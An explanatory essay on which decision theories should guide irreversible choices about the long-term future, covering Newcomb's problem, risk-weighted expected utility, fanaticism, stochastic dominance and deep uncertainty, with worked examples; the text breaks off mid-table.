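# Decision theory for choices that determine the long-term future: human practice or reflective endorsement

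## What is a decision theory, and how could one settle the long-term future?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and desires. The agent is usually a person, but it can also be a government, a company or an AI system. Philosophers, economists and statisticians all work on the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes it as a minimal account of rationality, which concerns how an agent's attitudes should fit together and leaves open which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable.

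A decision theory is a general rule for determining which option is rational given an agent's values and beliefs. The values determine how good each outcome would be, the beliefs determine how likely each outcome is, and the rule combines the two to evaluate the options. People often disagree about values and beliefs but almost never about the rule, largely because the candidate rules lead to the same choice in most everyday decisions.

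They can differ even in small examples, though. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. The table gives the value she puts on each outcome and, in brackets, how likely she thinks that outcome is if she takes the option in that row.

| | She passes | She fails |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 (90%) | −8 (10%) |
| Don't study | 5 (20%) | −2 (80%) |

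The usual rule is to maximise expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and take the option with the highest total. Studying comes to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying comes to 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. A more cautious rule is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −8 if she studies (a dull week and a failed exam) and −2 if she doesn't, so under this rule she should not study. The two rules lead to different choices even though her values and beliefs are the same.

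The standard way to get numbers like −8 is to measure values by gambles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with holidays. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and ask her what chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative, would seem exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If she answers three in four, Bangkok gets 0.75. The method assumes that people should value a gamble at its expectation, which is one of the things in dispute.

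The student could argue that she should not study, because she would rather have had the fun whether she is going to pass (5 rather than 1) or fail (−2 rather than −8). Decision theorists call this dominance reasoning, and it goes wrong here because studying changes her chance of passing. Dominance is a good guide only where the uncertain facts do not depend on the choice. "Depend" is hard to define, and the main theories disagree about what it means.

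### Three theories and one puzzle

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that is best in expectation, conditional on choosing it. Loosely, this is the act the agent would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. CDT is the dominant theory among specialists and EDT its traditional rival, according to the notes that open the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, an online conversation among philosophers and AI researchers. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is newer and comes from Wei Dai's 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Under UDT, an agent should follow the policy that was best in expectation before it made its observations. A policy is a complete plan for what to do given each possible observation.

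The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969. A woman faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or both boxes. Earlier, a predictor that has been right 99% of the time predicted her choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected her to take both. Nothing she does now will change the contents.

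| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under EDT she weights each outcome by its probability given the act:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Taking one box is worth far more. Under CDT, however, she treats the contents as fixed, since her act has no effect on them. Let p be her credence, or degree of belief, that the million is there. Taking one box is then worth p × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever the value of p.

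The theories conflict even when the predictor is much less than 99% accurate. Let R be its accuracy. EDT favours one box when R × 1,000,000 > (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000. The right-hand side equals 1,001,000 − 1,000,000 × R, so the condition becomes 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. EDT therefore picks one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, while CDT picks both boxes at every value of R.

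That low threshold makes the puzzle more realistic. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that someone with enough money and few scruples could stage a Newcomb problem today, by sorting people into categories and predicting that each person will do what others in the same category have tended to do. But Neal points out that the sums above assume the chooser thinks the predictor's accuracy applies to her whichever act she picks, even given everything she knows about herself. Suppose the predictor asked only whether she is a philosophy student, and she knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes. Then she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides, and under EDT too she should take both.

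In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, UDT recommends taking one box, as EDT does, because before the prediction a policy of taking one box had an expected value of $990,000 and a policy of taking both had one of $11,000. UDT and EDT give different recommendations if the million-dollar box is also transparent. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) works through that variant for FDT, a close relative of UDT. Under FDT, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision algorithm wherever that algorithm runs. If the agent can see the million, CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes, because the agent knows what they contain and $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000, because the predictor fills the box mainly for people who would leave the $1,000 behind.

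A Newcomb-like problem is any decision in which the agent's choice is correlated with something it does not cause, such as a prediction of that choice or the choice made by a copy of the agent. After fifty-seven years of argument since Nozick's paper, there is still no consensus about what to do in one.

### Judging a choice and making one

When we say a theory should "guide" a choice, we may mean it as a criterion of rightness or as a decision procedure. A criterion of rightness is a standard for which choices are rational, whether or not anyone consults it. A decision procedure is the method an agent uses to reach a choice. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the formulas for EDT and CDT can serve in either role, as a constraint on how an agent should evaluate its options or as a step-by-step algorithm for a person or machine. They also grant that nobody could solve the equations with a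 realistic model of the world, so any procedure that people or machines can run will be an approximation.

Drinking and driving is an everyday example. A plausible criterion for driving home is whether the benefits of the trip outweigh its risks, and a short drive on an empty road after two glasses of wine might occasionally meet it. But hardly anyone should use this criterion as a procedure for deciding whether to drive, because drinking impairs the judgment needed to apply it. People who follow the crude rule "never drive after drinking" make better choices, as measured by the criterion itself, than people who try to apply the criterion directly.

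A criterion can even count a procedure as rational and the act it leads to as irrational. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT has good reason, before the prediction, to turn herself into the kind of person who takes only one box, because doing so causes the predictor to fill that box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the resulting position, that cultivating the disposition is rational but the act it later produces is not. Anyone designing an institution or an AI system that will face predictors has to decide whether to care about the rationality of its dispositions or of its acts.

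We can also distinguish a person's actual decision procedure from her reflective one. Her actual procedure is how she decides now, including her attitude to risk, her rules of thumb and her inconsistencies. Her reflective procedure is the way of deciding she would endorse after long, well-informed thought. For example, a shopper might cross town to save $10 on a $20 kettle but not to save $10 on a $1,000 laptop. If she thinks it over, she may conclude that $10 buys the same groceries either way and start treating the two trips alike. Or she may decide that changing the habit isn't worth the effort, and keep it.

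So reflection need not lead anyone to decide by calculation. Most people who follow the drink-driving rule would presumably endorse it after any amount of thought, so their actual and reflective procedures are the same, at least on that point.

### Choices that fix what comes after

The effects of most choices fade, but a choice determines the long-term future when it leads to lock-in, a state in which nobody can, in practice, change some feature of the future any longer. The feature might be who holds power, which values the powerful hold, or how they divide resources. *AGI and lock in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI) could cause this. AGI is AI that can do roughly the full range of what people can do. In the paper's definition, a feature is locked in when its long-run outcome was in real doubt before some moment and far fewer possibilities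 have any serious chance afterwards. Lock-in in this sense does not require stagnation, and it also covers a regime whose rulers could change course but never will.

Most empires and creeds that their founders meant to be eternal have dissolved, which is a reason to doubt that anyone could settle the long-term future. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill replies that past rulers died, could not choose the next generation's values, and could not build institutions that would reliably keep serving their purposes. Advanced technology might remove each of these limits. MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in how good the future turns out to be by about a third, and attributes most of that reduction to things other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. The figure is his personal judgement, and he says he is not confident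 that these events will happen.

One such event is the division of space. If a star system is much easier to defend than to seize, whoever receives it at the start can keep it indefinitely. The groups that are strongest when settlement begins would keep their advantage under a "finders keepers" rule, as would the richest under an auction. Even a carefully designed scheme might rest on a mistake, which would last just as long. The question could also come up early, because Forethought estimates that sending small probes to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the galaxies beyond, would take minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* discusses a proposal to put an AI on each probe to stop colonists from taking what belongs to others, which would make the original division even harder to change. Two delegates negotiating that division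 could share the same values and forecasts and still vote differently, if one maximises expected value and the other will not risk a terrible outcome for the chance of a magnificent one.

Binding agreements between great powers are another case. Two countries could build an AI whose goal is to enforce a treaty between them, after each has verified that the other's military and police systems will obey it. MacAskill thinks this would be possible in principle once people can read an AI's goals from its internal workings, and both sides might want it to avoid war. Decision theory matters here because each side has to predict how a similar mind will behave. Negotiators who follow EDT may count their own restraint as evidence that the other side will show restraint too, while those who follow CDT give that evidence no weight unless their restraint causes the other side's.

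People could also hand decisions to AI systems outright. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that competently pursue a given set of values for millions of years, perhaps trillions. Such an institution would keep many copies of the specification of those values and use digital error correction to preserve it exactly. In hard cases it could consult a fresh copy of the original AI, which would have had no time to drift. The argument assumes that people learn to give an AI the goals they intend, and it concerns whether such institutions are feasible, not how likely anyone is to build them. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, favors giving most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values keep changing as they reflect, once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. An AI in that position would apply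 its decision theory to every later decision, so the decision theory could be locked in too.

### Why these choices are unusual

The student will sit other exams, and over many exams a rule that maximises expected value tends to produce an average result close to the expected value. This is the easiest argument for the rule. Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to averages when they compare theories by how much an agent would get from facing the same dilemma repeatedly. Nobody will divide the galaxy repeatedly, so anyone who defends expected value for that decision needs an argument that does not rely on long-run averages. This does not show that expected value is the wrong rule there.

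Mistakes are also hard to undo, and may become so before anyone notices. Forethought's essay describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a world government that is secure for ten years uses that time to secure itself for another twenty, then uses those twenty years to secure itself for forty more. Others would lose the chance to stop it well before it had any means of ruling for ever.

Most of the people who bear the consequences are not the ones who choose. Few would stop someone who likes long odds from betting her own savings. It is less clear that she may take the same odds on behalf of billions of people who do not yet exist and cannot object, or that a very cautious person may give up a great deal that those people might have had.

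Choices that determine the long-term future also give little feedback. Drivers hear about crashes and adjust, but by the time anyone could tell whether a constitution for the next million years was good, it might be impossible to amend. And there would be no second world, run on a different decision theory, to compare it with. Familiar choices share some of these features (having a child and starting a war are both irreversible), but few have all of them.

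### Two separate questions

Which decision theory should guide choices like these? This is easily confused with a second question, whether the theory should match the procedures people actually use or the ones they would endorse after reflection. A proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano answers the second question but leaves the first open. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, he suggests scoring an action by how good he would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection, and building an AI that picks the action with the best expected score. The proposal does not name CDT, EDT or any other theory. It leaves that to the reflecting person, and until then the AI relies on an interim procedure for acting sensibly while unsure what the answer will be. Someone could therefore accept the proposal without knowing whether they would end up taking one box or two in Newcomb's problem.

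Two philosophers who are both certain that CDT is correct could also disagree about who should use it. One might think it binds everyone, including people who would reject it after a lifetime of thought. The other might think that officials who act for billions of people should not decide by a theory most of those people have never heard of.

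## Should choices about the far future maximise expected value?

Suppose a world government has to make an irreversible choice between two plans for settling space. The cautious plan is certain to lead to a future worth 100. The ambitious plan has a 1% chance of leading to a future worth 20,000 and a 99% chance of leading to nothing of value. Its expected value is 0.01 × 20,000 = 200, so a government that maximises expected value chooses it, even though the government will almost certainly end up with nothing.

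If the choice came up often, long-run averages would favour the gamble, just as they favour maximising expected value for a student who sits many exams. With a single choice, a government that gambled would have a 1% chance of doing better than one that didn't. If the results of repeated choices were added together, a government that always gambled would have about a 63% chance of doing better over 100 choices and about a 93% chance over 1,000, and the chance would approach certainty as the number grew.

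*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) reports that most philosophers reject this long-run argument even for ordinary life. The standard version assumes an infinite series of independent gambles, which nobody faces. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) says a version may survive for moral choices, because how well the world goes depends on the separate decisions of many people, and their gains and losses can average out even if no single person repeats a gamble. But the outcome of a choice that fixes the whole future could average out only with the outcomes of choices made by civilisations elsewhere in the universe.

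### From axioms to expected utility

The usual argument today relies on axioms instead. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known version in 1947. They put four conditions on how an agent ranks gambles:

- **Completeness:** given any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
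- **Independence:** if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble that gives A with some probability and C otherwise to one that gives B with that same probability and C otherwise.

An agent who meets all four conditions ranks gambles as if she were maximising expected utility, which is calculated like expected value but with a number called utility in place of value. To find an outcome's utility, we compare it with gambles between the best outcome and the worst. Its utility is the chance of the best outcome in the gamble that is exactly as good, which is why Bangkok's utility is 0.75. Continuity guarantees that there is such a gamble. Suppose she faces a 50% chance of an outcome with utility 0.8 and a 50% chance of one with utility 0.4. By independence, she can swap each outcome for its equivalent gamble without making the whole better or worse. The result is a 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 =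 0.6 chance of the best outcome, and otherwise the worst. Every gamble reduces to a single number in this way, and she prefers the gamble with the higher number.

Independence is the contested axiom. The case for it is that the two gambles have the same result if C comes about, so C seems irrelevant to the choice between them. But someone might care about a feature of the whole gamble, such as whether it guarantees a decent result, and mixing in C can change that feature. Many people break the axiom in experiments that the economist Maurice Allais devised.

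Even someone who accepts all four axioms need not maximise expected value, because utility can be any increasing function of value. Suppose the government's utility is the square root of value. The cautious plan then has a utility of √100 = 10, and the ambitious plan has an expected utility of 0.01 × √20,000, or about 1.4, so the government maximises expected utility by choosing the cautious plan.

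The same freedom permits much odder choices. Tarsney imagines someone who cares only about saving lives and counts every life equally. The axioms do not require her to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving 10. They do not even require her to save 1,000 lives for certain rather than take a 1% chance of saving 1,001. Getting from expected utility to expected value requires the further premise that utility increases linearly with value. This premise does not follow from counting every life equally, because she can believe that the thousandth life matters as much as the first and still be unwilling to gamble with lives.

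### Weighing the worst case more heavily

The square-root government is cautious because it treats extra value as less and less important. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks this misdescribes many cautious people, who may want the larger prize in full but dislike how the gamble spreads its results. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013) she defends risk-weighted expected utility, which gives up independence. For a gamble with two possible outcomes, where p is the probability of the better one, its value is

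u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)].

Here u is utility and r is a risk function that runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. The agent starts with the utility of the worse outcome, which is the least she can get, and adds the possible improvement, weighted by r(p). If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², she is risk-averse, and a 1% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 0.01%. If utility equals value, the ambitious plan is then worth 0 + 0.0001 × 20,000 = 2, compared with 100 for the cautious one.

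With p² as her risk function, she values a gamble at the average result of the worse of two independent runs. Two runs of the ambitious plan both succeed only once in 10,000 times, so she refuses it as a one-off choice. But if she could commit to 1,000 ambitious plans and add up the results, the worse of two such series would average about 165,000, well above the 100,000 that caution guarantees, so she would accept. This makes precise the worry about choices that nobody can repeat. The drawback is that she would refuse each of the 1,000 gambles if she considered them one at a time, but accept them all as a package.

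The square-root government also values the ambitious plan at exactly 2 units, because 0.01 × √20,000 equals √2, or about 1.4. The two approaches recommend different plans if 10,000 units of value exist whatever the government does, say in a distant galaxy. The square-root government then compares √10,100, about 100.5, with 0.99 × √10,000 + 0.01 × √30,000, about 100.7, and chooses the ambitious plan. The risk-weighted government compares 10,100 with 10,002 and chooses the cautious one.

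Risk-weighting can have startling results when the future might be very bad as well as very good. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, applies it to longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are securing a long future and making it good. Most ways of making a long happy future more likely also make a long miserable one more likely, though by less. This may be a problem for someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes, though not for someone who maximises expected utility.

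In this made-up example, a long happy future is worth 100, extinction 0 and a long miserable future −100. The risk-weighted sum starts at −100, then adds 100 times r(the chance of avoiding misery) and 100 times r(the chance of happiness). The last column uses r(p) = p².

| | Happy | Extinct | Miserable | Expected value | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay extinction | 36% | 50% | 14% | 22 | −13.1 |
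| Do nothing | 30% | 60% | 10% | 20 | −10.0 |
| Hasten extinction | 24% | 70% | 6% | 18 | −5.9 |

The options rank in opposite orders in the two columns. Pettigrew shows that a risk-averse rule can favour hastening extinction when expected utility maximisation, with the same probabilities and utilities, favours delaying it. He also argues that morality requires a risk-averse rule. He expects many readers to take the result as refuting the ethical assumptions behind the longtermist argument, such as that only consequences matter, but he is agnostic about which lesson to draw.

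One argument for caution is that some of the people affected are averse to risk, but it is disputable whether their attitudes should govern choices that others make for them. A further problem is that who will exist depends partly on what we choose, so there may be no fixed group of future people whose caution we would be respecting.

A more practical reply accepts the risk aversion but denies that it favours extinction, because the government has options besides hastening extinction and doing nothing. Suppose it could leave the chance of extinction at 60% and improve how things go if people survive, so that happiness has a 35% chance and misery 5%. The risk-weighted value is then −100 + 90.25 + 12.25 = 2.5, which is higher than any row in the table and higher than certain extinction, which scores 0. The case against delaying extinction also depends on the numbers. Starting from the "do nothing"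 row, a small intervention raises the risk-weighted value if it increases the chance of happiness by more than three times as much as the chance of misery, and some efforts to prevent extinction may well do so. The argument therefore gives a risk-averse planner a strong reason to care about the quality of the future as well as its length, but a much weaker reason to hasten extinction.

### Fifty thousand good offers

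So far the chance of success has been 1%, but maximising expected value leads to much stranger choices when the chance is smaller and the prize larger. Fanaticism is the view that any chance of a good outcome, however small, is better than a certain modest good if the outcome is good enough. Wilkinson defines it more exactly: for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that getting V with probability ε (and otherwise nothing) is better than getting v for certain.

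Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either give it to a malaria charity and certainly save a life, or fund speculative research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. There is a tiny probability that funding the research would allow infinitely many blissful lives that could not otherwise exist. Even if that probability is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, the research has the higher expected value. Tiny changes in probability can also have enormous expected value when the number of possible lives is finite. Nick Bostrom has estimated that a spacefaring civilisation might support 10⁵² lives. If this estimate has a 1% chance of being right, cutting the risk of extinction by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point would add 10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives in expectation.

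Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why this result is hard to avoid, even though most people's first reaction is that a theory with it must be wrong. In their example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. This seems a very good deal, so she accepts. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps making offers, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

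| Trades made | Years of happy life | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | about 0.998 |
| 3 | 1,000 | about 0.997 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | less than 10⁻²¹ |

Suppose a woman holds a ticket for a longer life and makes 50,000 trades, each for a ticket that looks better than the one she has. Her last ticket is for an unimaginably long life but has less than one chance in a billion trillion of working, and she dies that night. If each ticket really is better than the one before, then by transitivity the last is better than the first.

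Whatever the particular numbers, anyone who ranks gambles must be *timid*, be *reckless*, or give up transitivity. A timid person will sometimes refuse any increase in a prize, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. Being reckless is nearly the same as being fanatical.

Risk-weighting alone means that a long shot needs a larger prize to be worth choosing, but it does not rule long shots out unless utility has an upper limit. With r(p) = p², a 1% chance of a prize beats a guaranteed 100 units of utility once the prize exceeds 1,000,000 units, and a one-in-a-billion chance does so once the prize exceeds 10²⁰.

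### What it costs to refuse

The most natural way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore small probabilities, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. But the probability of an outcome depends on how finely we describe it. A 50% chance of ten happy years is also a tiny chance of each of the countless ways those years could go, and someone who ignored all of these would ignore the ten years too. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by having the agent ignore the best and worst tails of a gamble, except to break ties. This solves the problem of description, but an agent who ignores chances below a threshold of 0.00001 will still give up any certain good for a 0.000011 chance of something large enough, which is hardly less fanatical. She will also rank a chance just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ lives no higher than a very slightly greater chance, just above it, of creating one.

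Ignoring probabilities below a threshold would also limit concern for the far future less than we might expect. Kosonen argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that discounting small probabilities does not undermine longtermism. The choices that matter most here may also not involve very small probabilities. For example, a government that writes the rules for dividing the galaxy could have a good chance of changing who owns it.

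*Bounding utility* keeps the four axioms and puts a ceiling on how good any outcome can be. If the prize is already near the ceiling, multiplying it by ten adds almost nothing, so the agent refuses the devil's next offer. But the ceiling also affects gambles with ordinary probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that 10¹⁰ extra years of happy life come very close to it, and compare two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second raises the happy years to 10⁸⁰ and lengthens the misery by one second. With bounded utility the first bet can be better, because the extra second of misery outweighs the additional happy years.

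How close we are to the ceiling also depends on things we cannot affect. If enough good things happened long ago in distant galaxies, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost nothing to the total. The agent may also chase long shots of a different kind. In a utopia with a well-documented happy past, she might pass up a modest benefit for everyone alive and instead help a few people on the remote chance that the history books are wrong, because the world would otherwise be too close to the ceiling for her help to matter. A ceiling is more believable for the value of extra years in one person's life than for the value of more people getting to live, and a limit on how much suffering can matter is even harder to accept.

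*Giving up transitivity* lets the woman say that each ticket is better than the last but that the final ticket is worse than the first. She then has no best ticket, since every ticket is worse than some other. Worse, the ticket she ends up with depends on the order in which she hears the offers. In a permanent settlement among nations, that would give enormous power to whoever sets the agenda. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined towards this solution, but they think it fair to become more confident in it, because their paper raises new problems for timidity and recklessness but not for giving up transitivity.

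Wilkinson adds an argument against the first two ways out. Multiplying every prize by the same amount seemingly should not change which of two gambles is better. Suppose someone denies fanaticism, so that for some small probability ε, no prize, however large, beats a certain 100. If some large prize at ε still beats a smaller certain good, say 1, then multiplying both prizes by 100 reverses the ranking, although the two choices have the same structure. Bounded utility has this consequence. If no prize at ε beats even the smallest certain good, then somewhere between ε and 1 lie two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that an astronomical prize at the lower one is no better than a trivial prize at the higher one. Ignoring small probabilities has this consequence, and nobody estimates the odds of a good galactic settlement precisely enough to apply a rule that depends on such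 small differences.

Accepting fanaticism causes problems too. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on without end. Each prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. A fanatic would therefore give up any prize she won for the chance to play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that anyone who is reckless faces a version of this problem, whether or not she accepts expected utility theory.

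A fanatic also becomes obsessed with infinite goods, since a tiny chance of one beats any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are nearly certain, and correct, that infinite value is impossible. They could build an excellent finite utopia, but as fanatics they would probably devote almost everything to research into infinite value instead, and never stop, because they would never become completely certain that it is impossible. The obsession might change little in practice for us, since a flourishing civilisation is probably also the best route to infinite value, but it might change a great deal for people about to commit the resources of a galaxy.

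Being unsure which theory of value is right does not avoid the problem either. If we apply expected utility theory to that uncertainty and respect any ranking on which all the theories agree, our overall utility has to be a weighted sum of theirs. If even one theory with positive weight is unbounded, the sum is unbounded too. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, discusses the same problem for the rule of averaging across moral theories.

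Intuition is still the strongest consideration on the other side. Wilkinson gives it little weight because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in 1 million chance. This is a fair reason to distrust our reactions to tiny probabilities, but it gives less support to the opposite judgement, because people have equally little feel for numbers like 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

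### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney looks for a middle position based on stochastic dominance, a principle that almost everyone accepts. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance for at least one level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket is worse if the coin lands heads, but it still dominates the first because it gives the same chance of winning at least $1 and a higher chance of winning at least $2.

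Nearly all decision theorists agree that choosing a dominated option is irrational. Tarsney proposes that this is the *only* constraint, so any option that nothing dominates is permissible. At first sight, this seems far too permissive. Neither the cautious plan nor the ambitious one dominates the other, because the cautious plan has a better chance of reaching 50 and the ambitious plan has a better chance of reaching 15,000. Similarly, neither a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives nor a 51% chance of saving 10 dominates the other.

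The case for the ambitious plan can be stronger when we count value that the choice does not affect. Suppose the government cares about the total value in the universe and is very unsure how much of it lies elsewhere. For each possible level of total value, it can ask which plan is more likely to carry the universe past that level. The cautious plan does so only if the rest of the universe falls short by no more than 100. The ambitious plan does so if the rest falls short by no more than 20,000 and the gamble succeeds. If the government's uncertainty is wide enough, a shortfall of up to 20,000 is nearly 200 times as likely as one of up to 100. Even with only a 1% chance that the gamble succeeds, the ambitious plan is then nearly twice as likely to make the difference. If this holds at every level, the ambitious plan dominates.

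How much uncertainty this takes depends on the shape of its distribution. Suppose it follows a double-exponential curve, which is peaked in the middle with fairly fat tails. Then the 1% chance of 20,000 dominates a certain 100 once the government's estimate of the background is off by about 12,500 units on average. For a 50% chance of 400, which also has an expected value of 200, an average error of about 164 is enough. For a one-in-a-billion chance of 200 billion, the average error must be about 125 billion. Tarsney proves in general that an option with higher expected value comes to dominate with enough background uncertainty, but that far more is needed when its advantage rests on a tiny chance of an enormous prize. So the theory can require people to maximise expected value in ordinary cases while allowing them to turn down the most extreme long shots.

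Which cases dominance can settle is an empirical matter. Tarsney argues that we should be uncertain enough about the universe, including how many inhabited planets it contains, for dominance to settle many cases where the chance of success is as low as one in a billion. If so, even a very cautious planner who cares about total value would often be irrational to refuse such a gamble.

The result also requires the background to be independent of the choice. A government deciding the entire reachable future can therefore count only the past and places beyond its reach as background, though uncertainty about those could still be large.

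Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, thinks it absurd to replace expected value altogether, and recommends dominance as a backup when expected values fail. Dominance works well in such cases. For example, adding one unit to every prize in the St Petersburg gamble clearly improves it, but the expected value is infinite both before and after. Stochastic dominance ranks the improved gamble higher.

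Dominance runs into a different difficulty when people have no settled preference between some outcomes. Suppose a planner cannot rank a future rich in art against one rich in science, and a coin toss has decided which future is in which of two closed boxes. Someone then adds a small bonus to the left-hand box. If she considers only the probabilities, she should choose that box, since it offers the same chances as the other plus a bonus. But whichever way the coin fell, she would have no preference between the contents of the two boxes, because the bonus is too small to settle the comparison between art and science. Philosophers call this problem opaque sweetening, and *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) discusses it.

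### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson turns Tarsney's result into an argument for fanaticism. Someone who denies fanaticism thinks that some gamble is no better than a sure modest good, however large the gamble's prize. But she is also uncertain how much value there was in ancient Egypt. If that uncertainty has the right shape, with very fat tails, and the prize is large enough, the gamble stochastically dominates the modest good once her uncertainty about Egypt is included, and she has to say that the gamble is better. Her choice about the future therefore depends on her uncertainty about ancient Egypt, even though she cannot change what happened there.

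The argument gets stronger if she could settle the question by research. Suppose she is uncertain how much value there was in the ancient Indus Valley, and years of digging would reveal the exact amount. Once she knew the amount, whatever it was, it would be a fixed addition to both options, and she would again think the gamble no better. So she must prefer the gamble now while certain that she would withdraw that preference if she learned more. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism.

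But fanatics also violate the principle behind this argument. Given two independent St Petersburg gambles, A and B, a fanatic would swap any payout from B for A, so by the Indus Valley reasoning she should prefer A to B before learning what B pays. By the same reasoning, she should also prefer B to A. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, argues that neither Wilkinson's argument nor a related one from Beckstead and Thomas is persuasive as it stands, because both rely on general principles that are inconsistent with fanaticism, but thinks that restricted versions of those principles could rescue both arguments. Wilkinson (2023), in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, replies that the premises of the Egyptian argument can be defended and that it remains compelling.

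A fanatic could limit the principle to gambles with finitely many outcomes, which would keep Wilkinson's conclusion but exclude the St Petersburg gamble. It is not obvious why the principle should stop there, though. If it fails for some gambles, a person who rejects fanaticism can ask why she should trust it for the gambles she faces, especially as her problem also starts from uncertainty with unbounded tails. These arguments are not a proof.

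### When nobody can supply the probabilities

All of this assumes that the government knows the odds. Suppose instead that the evidence doesn't settle the ambitious plan's chance of success, and any estimate from 0.2% to 2% is reasonable. The plan's expected value could then be anywhere from 40 to 400, and it beats the cautious plan only if the chance is above 0.5%.

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that we are in this position about the long-run effects of nearly everything we do. His main example compares two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a seriously ill child. The Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, looks obviously better, because the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that it achieved something as good as saving a young child's life for between $757 and $3,197.

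Saving children's lives with bed nets may raise the population, or may lower it if parents respond by having fewer children, and the studies disagree. A larger population may damage the environment or speed up innovation. Either could slightly change the risk of human extinction, and nobody can say whether the nets would raise or lower that risk overall. If the long-run future matters as much as longtermists think, a change of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point in the risk could outweigh all the direct benefits of the nets.

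Mogensen thinks that picking a best guess and maximising expected value would understate how little we know. He represents a reasonable person's beliefs with a set of probability functions, each a complete assignment of probabilities that her evidence allows. Under the *maximality rule* he considers, she prefers one option to another only if it has higher expected value on every function in the set, and she may choose any option unless she prefers another to it. If some function in the set favours Make-A-Wish, she need not prefer the bed nets. Similarly, the world government may choose either plan, because caution has higher expected value at 0.2% and ambition has higher expected value at 2%.

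The rule has awkward features. Suppose there are two functions in the set, and three options with these expected values:

| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 0 |
| Option B | 0 | 10 |
| Option C | 4 | 4 |

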